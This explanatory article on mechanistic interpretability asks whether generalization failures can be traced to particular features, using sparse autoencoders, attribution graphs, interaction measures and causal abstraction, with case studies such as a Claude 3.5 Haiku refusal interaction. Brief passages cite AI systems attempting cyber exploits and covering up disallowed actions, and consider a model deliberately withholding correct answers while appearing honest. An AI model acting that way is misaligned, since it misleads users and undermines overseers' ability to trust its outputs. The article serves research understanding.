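# Can every generalization failure of a neural network be traced to particular internal features?

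## Features, circuits and generalization failures

A neural network is a program that computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples. The network generalizes if it also handles new inputs well. A generalization failure occurs when a model that does well on inputs like its training data gives a wrong or unwanted output on inputs that differ from that data. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside networks for the mechanisms behind generalization. It describes these mechanisms mostly in terms of features, the properties of an input that a network represents internally. Whether every generalization failure can be traced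 to particular features is an open question.

A small case shows why the question is hard to answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. The model got all of them right. When the researchers put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Yet in roughly 93% of cases, a feature that marks the correct answer was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one.

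The researchers found a single refusal feature, normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Accuracy rose to 93% when they turned it down, so perhaps the feature was active where it should not have been. Another possible explanation is that every feature worked normally. The prompt did contain a harmful sentence, the harm-detecting features detected it, the refusal feature responded as it does to other harmful requests, and the correct-answer feature marked the right option. On this explanation, the failure came from how these features interacted in the step that selects an option. Turning down the refusal feature would raise accuracy in either case, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

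### From activations to features

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes new numbers to the next layer. The numbers that a particular input produces are its activations. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from several others and outputs one number.

Language models such as Claude are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of activations, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer reads the current list x, computes something from it and adds the result, so that x becomes x + layer(x). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main kinds of layer: multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information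 within a position, and attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads. In each head, the current position supplies a query and other positions supply keys, and the better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. In the Haiku case, certain heads normally match the correct option and copy its letter forward, but this matching went wrong after the harmful sentence.

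Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A thousand activations, for example, give a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the further that point lies along the "red" direction, the more strongly the network represents red. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) split this idea into two claims. The first is that concepts combine by adding their vectors, so a red circle is represented roughly by the "red" vector plus the "circle" vector. The second is that the scale of a vector is the intensity of its concept. Many concepts seem to work this way, but the review cites evidence that some concepts in some models do not.

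*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses the coloured shapes to compare ways of storing the same information. A network could have one neuron for every pairing of colour and shape, or one neuron per colour and one per shape, with two active at a time. It could also give each pairing its own pattern across four neurons, as four binary digits can represent sixteen numbers.

The last of these is an extreme case of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so that feature directions overlap. A layer of m neurons that are each either on or off has 2^m possible states. If n features can occur in any combination, the network needs 2^n states to tell the combinations apart, so n cannot exceed m. But when most features are absent most of the time, most combinations never occur, and the network can use the spare states to represent more features. *God Help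 Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which two neurons represent five concepts. "Dog" is 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, while "apple" is 1 and 0.5. With this encoding, "dog" and "heart" together may be read as "apple". This confusion matters little if dogs and hearts rarely appear together, as can be the case in the training data, but an unfamiliar input may contain both.

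If features overlap, individual neurons will not show them cleanly. The standard tool for separating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to approximate activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Its encoder turns the activations x into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, …, nearly all zero. Its decoder adds up the corresponding directions, weighted by these strengths, to get the approximation x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖² and, through a separate penalty, the amount of feature activity. For a red circle, a good SAE would return something near 1 for "red", something near 1 for "circle" and zero for every other feature.

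Real dictionaries are imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. They also describe absorption, in which a feature for "begins with e" can fail to activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant feature already covers that word. Someone looking for the feature behind a failure could easily mistake this inactivity for a fault in the model.

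Researchers also disagree about whether the dictionary is needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that larger models need more neurons per token, even if those neurons are a smaller share of the total.

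### Circuits and attribution graphs

A feature affects a network's behaviour only through its connections to other components. A circuit is a set of internal components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) also requires a circuit to be minimal.

An attribution graph maps the steps from one prompt to one output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first replace the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE trained to reproduce those layers' output. The graph's nodes are the features active on the prompt, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the features miss. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection. The edges into t add up to its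 total input, so each edge shows how much its source contributed. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

In one worked example, the model is given the name of a made-up organisation and the start of its acronym, "National Digital Analytics Group (N", and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in its correct position in the acronym, and all three end at features that promote "DAG".

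Such a graph is a hypothesis about the model. The best transcoder for the 18-layer test model gave the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. Error terms correct the output for any single prompt, but the original model may still compute that output differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by perturbing features, and the rest of the model mostly changes as the graph predicts. A more serious limit here is that the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what a head copied but not why the head attended there. The Haiku failure arose at that step, so a graph of this kind would have missed its cause. Kamath and colleagues have since extended the method to explain attention patterns through interactions between features.

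### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. If a probe can separate activations for red objects from all others, the activations contain information about redness, but the model may not use that information or even have a "red" feature. In Olah's first code, each neuron stands for one pairing of colour and shape. A linear probe can read "red" from this code by adding up the neurons for red circle, red square and the other red shapes, though nothing in the network stands for red by itself. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is missing, since the four-neuron code contains all the colours but a linear probe cannot pick out most of them.

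To learn what a model uses, researchers have to change part of it and observe the effect. One method is ablation, which deletes an activation, usually by setting it to zero. If a behaviour then disappears, it depended on the deleted activation in some way. The activation may have contributed even if the behaviour persists, because some networks have backup components that take over. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that perturbations can take a model off its training distribution and cause odd behaviour of their own. An experimenter studying behaviour on unfamiliar inputs may therefore create one failure while looking for another.

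Steering turns a feature up or down by adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. The Haiku researchers used it to restore the right answers. Steering shows that a feature can control a behaviour, but not that it did so in the ordinary run. It can also lower performance. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a trade-off similar to the one in concurrent work on Claude 3 Sonnet, where steering reduced social biases but also lowered performance.

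Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run to see how the output changes. For example, if copying an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" changes the output from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carries information about which country is in question. The method cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city. The results therefore depend on the choice of the second prompt, and the right choice may be far from obvious for an unfamiliar input.

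### Kinds of generalization failure

In the simplest kind of generalization failure, the input's content stays the same but its surface form changes. Language models can make errors when certain phrases swap places. Image models tend to rely on texture more than people do. They may identify an elephant by its hide rather than its shape, and so may misclassify one whose texture has been changed.

A different kind of failure occurs when a correlation reverses, so that a property that accompanied the right answer throughout training no longer does, or now accompanies a wrong one. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model should do well on anglers' snapshots, but it could miss a fish in open water or mistake a shoe in someone's hand for a fish. It could make both errors even if its feature for fingers correctly registered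 whether fingers were present.

Compositional generalization is the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. The second diagnosis of the Haiku case applies most naturally to failures of compositional generalization. Suppose a network was trained on red circles, blue circles and blue squares, but never on a red square. If it has a separate neuron for each familiar pairing, it has none for red squares, whereas a network with separate "red" and "square" features can at least represent one, though later layers may still mishandle the sum of the two features.

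The last kind is misbehaviour in new situations after training, where a model trained to act well across some range of cases acts badly outside it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists examples from Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. The Haiku failure arguably belongs here as well, since the base model, the version before assistant training, still answers every question correctly with the harmful sentences in place. This kind is hard to define precisely because nobody has a precise measure of how far a situation lies from the training data, and "unwanted" depends on what the developers wanted. A single failure can also fall under two kinds.

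### What depends on the answer

Interpretability researchers have long wanted to find failures before they happen. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped that reverse engineering might explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) judges the recent claims about neurons against this aim. If failures always lie in features that someone can name, researchers can pursue the aim directly by listing the features, inspecting each one, and fixing or watching the bad ones. Sharkey and colleagues give an example of this approach, which they call "enumerative safety". They say that if researchers could identify every component of a model and found none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the model is probably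 unable to explain how to make them.

If failures lie in combinations of features, a complete list of sound features guarantees much less. The largest dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku have 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups. The features in most pairs presumably never affect each other, and in principle the weights show which ones could. But when the researchers read connections directly from the weights of their substitute model, interference often made those connections harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt.

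A list of active features also doesn't fully describe what a network represents. A scene with a red circle and a blue square activates "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and so does a scene with a blue circle and a red square. The network needs something else to tie each colour to its shape. *Relational Composition* (2024) points out that networks may do this with vectors that, like name tags, refer to an object without describing it. A researcher who searched only for meaningful features could overlook such a vector or discard it as noise, and so lose the information about which shape was red.

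## What it means to trace a failure to a feature

In one sense, we know without any experiment that every failure of a network has an internal cause, because the network computes its output from its activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that in this sense researchers already know all the low-level causes of a model's behaviour, since they can read every weight and activation. Researchers can also be certain of repairing the output if they replace everything that one layer passes on with that layer's activations from a successful run, because the remaining layers will then reproduce the successful output.

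Tracing a failure to features is informative only if the features are few, can be named, explain the failure, and predict which other inputs will fail. For example, "The model misses this fish because it relies on a feature for fingers" implies that the model will also miss fish in tanks and buckets, where no fingers are visible. That prediction could be false. There is no agreed limit on the number of features, but the explanation becomes closer to trivial if correcting one answer requires changing thousands of them.

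### Four possible findings

An investigation of this kind can end in a faulty feature, a misweighted feature, a faulty combination, or no local cause at all.

A feature is faulty if it is inactive when the property it represents is present, or active when that property is absent. For example, a "fingers" feature is faulty if it is active on a picture of asparagus. To detect such faults, researchers compare the feature's activity with labels for the property, made by people who have not seen the model's answers. In the matching repair test, they set the feature to the value it should have had and check whether the model then gives the right answer.

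A misweighted feature passes that comparison but counts too much or too little in the output. It pushes the output by the same wrong amount whatever else the input contains. The "fingers" feature would be misweighted if it detected fingers accurately but raised the score for "fish" on every picture of a hand.

In a faulty combination, each feature is correct and has the right effect by itself, and the failure appears only when they are active together. To distinguish this from misweighting, researchers have to measure a feature's effect both with its companion active and with the companion removed. A misweighted feature has the wrong effect in both cases.

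The last possibility is that researchers find no small set of features whose correction restores the output. This result depends partly on how they searched, since they may have used a poor dictionary or changed features one at a time when two had to change together.

We need a standard from outside the network to judge whether a feature is "correct" or has the "right effect". The standard is obvious for "red" but not for the refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Someone who takes that feature to mean "this prompt contains something harmful" will call it correct, while someone who takes it to mean "this question should go unanswered" will call it faulty.

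### Measuring an interaction

Take again the network trained only on red circles, blue circles and blue squares, and suppose it has to accept any shape that is red or square and reject everything else. Let a be its "red" feature and b its "square" feature, and let v(T) be the output score when only the features in the set T are active. The network accepts a shape if the score is positive, so a positive score is correct for a red square. These are the scores when researchers run it on a red square and remove neither, one or both of the features:

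| Active features | Score v | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | reject |
| a | 2 | accept |
| b | 1 | accept |
| a and b | −1 | reject |

The network is right about everything in its training data but wrong about red squares. This mistake is easy to learn because "red or square" and "red or square but not both" give the same answers on all three kinds of training shape.

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. For a set of features S, the formula is

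I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| and |T| are the numbers of features in the two sets. The subsets include S itself and the empty set, and the sign alternates with the size of T. For the pair this gives

I(a and b) = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none) = −1 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −4.

Separately the two features contribute 2 and 1, so their sum would be 3. The actual score is 4 lower.

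Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend and use it to study coalitions of players. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes it as the benefit that variables bring by acting together, beyond what they bring alone or in smaller groups. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied it to the inputs of networks. In "sit down and take it easy", the last three words jointly push a model towards the meaning "calm down", and masking any one of them removes the effect.

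Ren and colleagues proved that the interactions reproduce the network's score exactly, whichever inputs are masked. In the red-square example, the score is 0 + 2 + 1 − 4 = −1. This identity holds for any function, so we can't learn how networks work from it alone. Their more informative result is that, in experiments, 10 to 100 of the 2^n possible interactions among n inputs were usually enough to approximate the output.

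Researchers often want one number per feature instead of a list of interactions. A common choice is the Shapley value, the average change in the score when a feature is added, taken over every order of adding the features. Feature a adds 2 if it comes first and subtracts 2 if it comes after b, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature b adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes after a, so its value is −1. Splitting each interaction equally among its members gives the same values: 2 − 2 = 0 for a, and 1 − 2 = −1 for b.

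Both a and b play the same part in the failure, and b gives the right answer by itself. But b has a lower value than a because its own contribution is smaller and offsets less of its half of the −4. Anyone who read only these values would therefore blame b alone.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured such interactions in real language models in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They took the 16 most active SAE features at one position in a prompt, kept or removed random subsets of them, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They then predicted how new subsets would rank. Using only the features' separate effects, the predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true one, and adding pairwise interactions raised this to 0.996. The features' effects were therefore very nearly additive on the tasks tested, which included subject-verb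 agreement and recalling facts.

The effects added up much less well when Ma and colleagues steered a model with combinations of 16 published steering directions and measured its responses to 1,400 exam questions. The directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%. The near-additive result also comes mostly from late layers, where little computation remains for features to interact. Its tasks were ordinary, but a failure like the red square depends on a combination that ordinary inputs rarely contain, so small interactions on familiar prompts are only weak evidence against such failures.

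### Levers and causes

Removing either feature repairs the red square: without a the score is 1, and without b it is 2. Weakening a feature can also work. Suppose the score varies smoothly with the strengths of the features, as 2a + b − 4ab. Reducing "red" to a quarter of its strength then gives the red square a score of 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, and red circles still pass with 0.5. This fix might satisfy an engineer, but it would be wrong to report that the "red" feature had been faulty or too strong.

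A successful repair identifies a part of the network whose adjustment changes the output. That part need not be where the error lies, and it may have played no role in causing the error. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used probes to pick 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful. The same kind of edit at 16 random heads had much less effect, which looked like good evidence that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

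Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each location. At the chosen heads, it worked about as well as retraining the whole model to be truthful, but so did the best edits at the random heads. When they edited single heads picked at random, 5 of the 24 they tried were each enough. Truthfulness can hardly be stored separately in all of these places, so researchers with enough freedom to design the edit can apparently write the wanted behaviour into the model almost anywhere. A repair that only returns a feature to a value it would normally have is therefore better evidence than one designed by an optimizer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) adds that a successful edit does not show that its location was necessary for the behaviour or the best place to intervene.

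A feature is necessary for a failure if the failure disappears without it, and sufficient if it produces the failure without help from the others. In the red square example, each feature is necessary and neither is sufficient. In other cases, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Suppose a classifier mistakes a shoe for a fish because the photograph shows fingers and a fishing rod, either of which would have been enough. The score is 1 with neither feature and −1 with one or both. Removing only one feature doesn't fix the error, although both push the model towards it. The interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2, and in this case Shapley values sensibly assign −1 to each feature.

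Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares such cases with a puzzle from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once and break it. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither was a cause if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the related case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A backup component in a network is like Billy's rock in the second case, because researchers can see its effect only after they remove the component it backs up.

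Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing active components and by activating inactive ones. In the shoe example, activating "fingers" in a run where neither feature is active would reveal its effect. He also points out that when several causes in a network produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Nobody, he notes, had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The amount of redundancy in real models is relevant to the failures for which researchers have found no local cause.

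*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) summarizes a definition of causation that covers both patterns, in which a cause is a necessary member of some set that is sufficient for the outcome. "Fingers" qualifies because it forms a sufficient set by itself. "Red" qualifies because it and "square" are sufficient together and neither can be left out. By this definition "red" is a cause of the failure, but it is not a faulty feature. Calling a feature faulty adds the claim that it departed from what it should have been, and removing and restoring features cannot establish that.

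An output may depend on one feature, and that feature on an earlier one, even though changing the earlier feature makes no difference to the output. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder coming, ducks and survives. The survival depended on the ducking and the ducking on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Researchers tracing a failure backwards through the layers therefore have to test the whole chain as well as its links.

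The results also depend on what "removing" a feature means. In practice, its value is replaced with a baseline, which may be zero, its average, or its value on another input. Zero is a natural choice for SAE features, which are usually inactive, but it can be arbitrary for neurons. Averages can be worse, because they may be values that no input produces. For example, if the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average can be the centre.

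In the red-square example, suppose researchers use each feature's average strength, 0.5, as the baseline. Replacing "red" now gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is too low for the network to accept the shape. Replacing "square" gives 2 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is high enough. Only one of the two repairs still works, and the interaction shrinks from −4 to −1. Ren and colleagues tune the baseline to make the list of interactions shorter, so such lists partly reflect researchers' choices.

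### Comparing a network with an algorithm

If a fault is a departure from what should have happened, researchers need an account of what should have happened inside the network. Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, is a way to state and test such an account. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with named variables, propose which parts of the network carry each variable, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

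Geiger and colleagues use a worked example in which the task is to judge two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and its last step compares the two. They built a small network by hand to implement this algorithm, with four neurons assigned to each variable.

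The test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that researchers carry out on the algorithm and the network in parallel. For example, in the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". In a second input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, only the second pair matches. If researchers replace the first-pair variable in the first input with the one from the second, the algorithm has two pairs that don't match and its answer becomes "true". Copying the values of the four corresponding neurons should change the network's answer in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. It is 100% for the hand-built network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that, for large models, researchers in practice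 aim for an approximate match.

For the red square, the method distinguishes a faulty feature from an error in how the network uses its features. Suppose the algorithm is "accept if red or square". If the part of the network that should represent "red" holds the value for "not red" when the shape is red, the feature is faulty. If the "red" and "square" variables both have the correct values and the answer is still wrong, the error is in the step that uses them.

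The swaps can reveal this failure before anyone shows the network a red square. The three kinds of training shape allow nine ways to copy "red" from one run into another, counting a shape paired with itself. The network and the algorithm agree on eight of them. When "red" is copied from a red circle into a blue square, the algorithm accepts the result but the network rejects it. This test works only if the network stores "red" separately from "square" and the researchers have found where it stores "red".

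*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which several incompatible algorithms passed such tests on the same network, so high accuracy does not prove that an account is the only one that fits. Researchers have also found matches in networks with random weights when they used a flexible enough way of assigning variables to activations. The method of Geiger and colleagues gives a meaning only to activations that some input in the study produces, so a strange input may produce activations that have no meaning in the account.

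### The choice of dictionary

The same failure can be classified differently without any change to the network. So far the red square has been a faulty combination. Suppose another researcher trains a new dictionary on the same network, and it contains a third feature, c, which is active exactly when a shape is both red and square. The score is now 2a + b − 4c, which has no interaction term, and the failure can be traced to c alone. If the researcher interprets c by its effect, as "reject this shape", then c is a faulty feature, because it is active on a shape that the network should accept. If the researcher interprets c as "red square", then c is correct and its weight of −4 is the mistake.

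Merging several variables into one, an operation that Geiger and colleagues describe, can also change the verdict. If "red" and "square" become a single variable with four values, no interaction between them can appear, because only one variable is left. Merging a whole layer this way gives every failure exactly one internal cause, which is the trivial reading again.

Some existing methods build in such choices deliberately. *PolySAE* (2026) presents a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose decoder includes terms for pairs and triples of features, so it can represent a combination without giving it a feature of its own. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) instead describes a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, trained on a small story-writing model with a penalty on interactions between features. The resulting dictionary had fewer interactions than one trained on the same model without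 the penalty.

To measure the effect of the dictionary, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 SAE directions within the space they span, which gave 16 new units with the same total, and repeated their experiment. The rotated units interacted more than the original ones in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the share of variation that the units' separate effects could not explain rose from about 2% to 12%.

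Even if the answer depends on the dictionary, it is still meaningful to ask whether a failure lies in a feature or in a combination, because different dictionaries can imply different predictions. The dictionary with c, unlike the one without it, implies that someone could raise the score to 3 by switching c off and leaving "red" and "square" alone. This is possible if the network has a component that detects red squares. If later layers combine "red" and "square" directly, there is no such component to switch off, and the prediction fails.

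Simplicity also constrains the choice. Suppose the network should also accept triangles and stars, but rejects red ones. A dictionary with a feature for each bad pairing needs a new entry for each shape, and can't be used to predict whether the next shape will fail. The rule that "red" clashes with any acceptable shape covers all of these cases and predicts that the same failure will occur with others. If the network fails only on red squares, that rule is false and the dictionary needs just one extra feature.

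Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo that makes a similar point about how finely to divide features. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Citing the crimson as the cause would be misleading, because it suggests the bird would have ignored scarlet. A feature can similarly be too narrow to explain a failure, and testing neighbouring inputs will show this.

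Simplicity alone can't always determine which circuit explains a system's behavior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a system that copies an input bit to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either holds a 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are equally small and the system is symmetrical, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. Interventions can rule out both. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which the B-only circuit does not predict. The same test on B rules out the A-only circuit, leaving only the larger circuit that contains both.

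An explanation in terms of features should predict failures better than one that the same method extracts from a randomized network. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparent brain responses from a standard analysis. In a similar check on the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on copies of BERT with random weights.

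The same work argues that once researchers have fixed which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to score its errors, the best explanation is an objective fact about the network. Researchers still have to choose the questions, but the purpose of explaining generalization failures largely settles that choice, because the explanation should predict behaviour on inputs that nobody used to construct it. There is some evidence that explanations can do this. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used causal variables found on familiar inputs to predict which unfamiliar ones a model would get right. When several explanations fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the Haiku case, that means reporting both the faulty refusal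 feature and the faulty combination as possible explanations until an experiment separates them.

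## Failures traced to one or a few features

The best evidence for tracing comes from experiments in which researchers change one or a few features and the model's behaviour changes too. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku case, Anthropic's researchers repaired the failure this way and also examined the attention step at which the model picked the wrong option. Their examination helps to decide whether the failure came from a faulty refusal feature or a faulty combination.

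### Two features, one lever

If an attention head's query and key are both sums of features, its score for a position splits into one term for each pair:

score = Σ qᵢ × kⱼ × wᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the strength of feature i in the query, kⱼ is the strength of feature j at a given answer option, and wᵢⱼ is the head's fixed weight for that pair of features. On an ordinary question, the head gives positive weight to the pairing of a query feature for "a multiple-choice answer is needed" with key features for "correct answer", so it copies from the right option.

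The harmful sentence activates another pair of features. The refusal feature is active in the query, harm-detecting features are active in the keys, and the weight between them is negative, so the more harmful an option appears, the less attention it gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal pair adds 3 to the right option's score and 1 to the wrong option's, while the harm pair subtracts 4 from the right option's and 1 from the wrong option's. The totals are −1 and 0, so the head copies the wrong letter. Because the harm pair has an effect only when both sides are active, setting the refusal feature to zero removes that effect however strong the harm features are, and the totals return to 3 and 1.

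The researchers compared the interaction between refusal and harm detection with the same interaction for 1,000 random pairs of features in one of these heads. It lay 3.4 standard deviations below the random pairs' average. The interaction between refusal and "correct answer" was negligible, so the refusal feature does not suppress the right answer directly. They also ruled out a later layer reversing a correct choice, because the heads had already stopped reliably favouring the right option. Steering only the query side of some middle-layer heads worked as well as steering the feature in general.

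By the arithmetic above, turning down harm detection on the right option should also work, since the totals would be 3 and 0, but it did not consistently restore the right answers. Turning harm detection up on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to steer at earlier layers and at more of them. They suggest that the model may assess harm with several features across many layers, in which case weakening one leaves the rest in place. Parts of the activations that their dictionary did not capture also interacted with the refusal feature. The failure involves one known feature in the query and an uncertain number in the keys, so "faulty combination" is the better description. Whether the refusal feature should have been active at all still depends on what one takes it to represent.

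This may also have been deliberate withholding rather than a generalization failure. A model that recognised the right letter and aimed to hide it could pick the other letter every time, which would put its accuracy near 0%. An accuracy of 48.1% looks more like two signals that roughly cancel, but a model could also hide the answer by choosing at random.

The researchers found similar interactions when a user lists medical symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, and when a user asks for a fake invoice and the model offers a template for a genuine one. In those conversations, the mechanism leads the model to refuse openly or visibly offer an alternative, which is presumably what the developers wanted. A two-option question allows neither, so the user gets a wrong answer that looks like an honest one. This seems to be a refusal policy that generalized badly to a new format. Anthropic presents the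 work as preliminary, and its researchers do not know whether the mechanism arose during assistant training or already existed in the base model.

### Removing an unintended cue

Unlike the Haiku researchers, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) worked without examples of the failure when they tried to repair a classifier in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a balanced set that also contained female professors and male nurses, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time overall and 24.4% of the time in its worst group.

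Their method, SHIFT, first estimates how much ablating each SAE feature would change the classifier's performance. Ablating every feature separately would be slow, so Marks and colleagues used gradients, which measure how fast performance changes as a feature changes. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects, read texts on which each one was active, and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. Many of the 55 concerned gender, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

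| Classifier | Profession correct (%) | Output matches gender (%) | Worst group correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.0 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 80.6 | 65.6 | 46.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

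A classifier that ignores gender would match gender about 50% of the time. Retraining on only the original, one-sided data brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them automatically with access to the balanced labels. Marks and colleagues tried the same inspection with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They tested only one small model, so this result does not settle the later dispute about neurons.

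The "few features" here were 55 of the circuit's 67. The explanation is informative because the person who removed them could describe most of them in a word. The gender features may well have been accurate, and if so, the classifier failed because it relied on them. Gender is also an unusually easy cue to recognise. The inspection could have missed a cue with no familiar name, or one hidden in the 1–15% of the variance in the activations that the dictionaries left unexplained.

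Later work uses the same kind of test to study why a model succeeds on new tasks. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one base model in two ways on the same data, by imitation of examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In problems that only the reinforcement-learned model solved, they found a compact set of features shared across tasks. Disabling these features significantly reduced that model's ability to generalize, and amplifying them improved the base model. The evidence therefore comes from both disabling and amplifying features, whereas in SHIFT, Marks and colleagues only removed them.

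### Familiar names and invented facts

Language models sometimes invent facts about people and things they know little about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track whether a model recognises a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each SAE feature they computed

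separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active,

and the reverse for features that mark unknown names. They then chose the features whose lowest score across the four categories was highest. This favours features that work for names in general over ones that only recognise, say, athletes.

Turning up the "unknown name" feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Editing the weights so that no component could write to that feature's direction made refusals much rarer. Turning up the "known name" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though it could make the model invent an answer about a player who does not exist. Ten random features at the same strength served as controls. Larger models showed similar but weaker effects.

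Part of the mechanism lies in attention heads that normally copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. These heads attend less to unknown names. Turning up the "unknown name" feature reduces their attention even to a famous name, so the feature affects recall as well as refusal.

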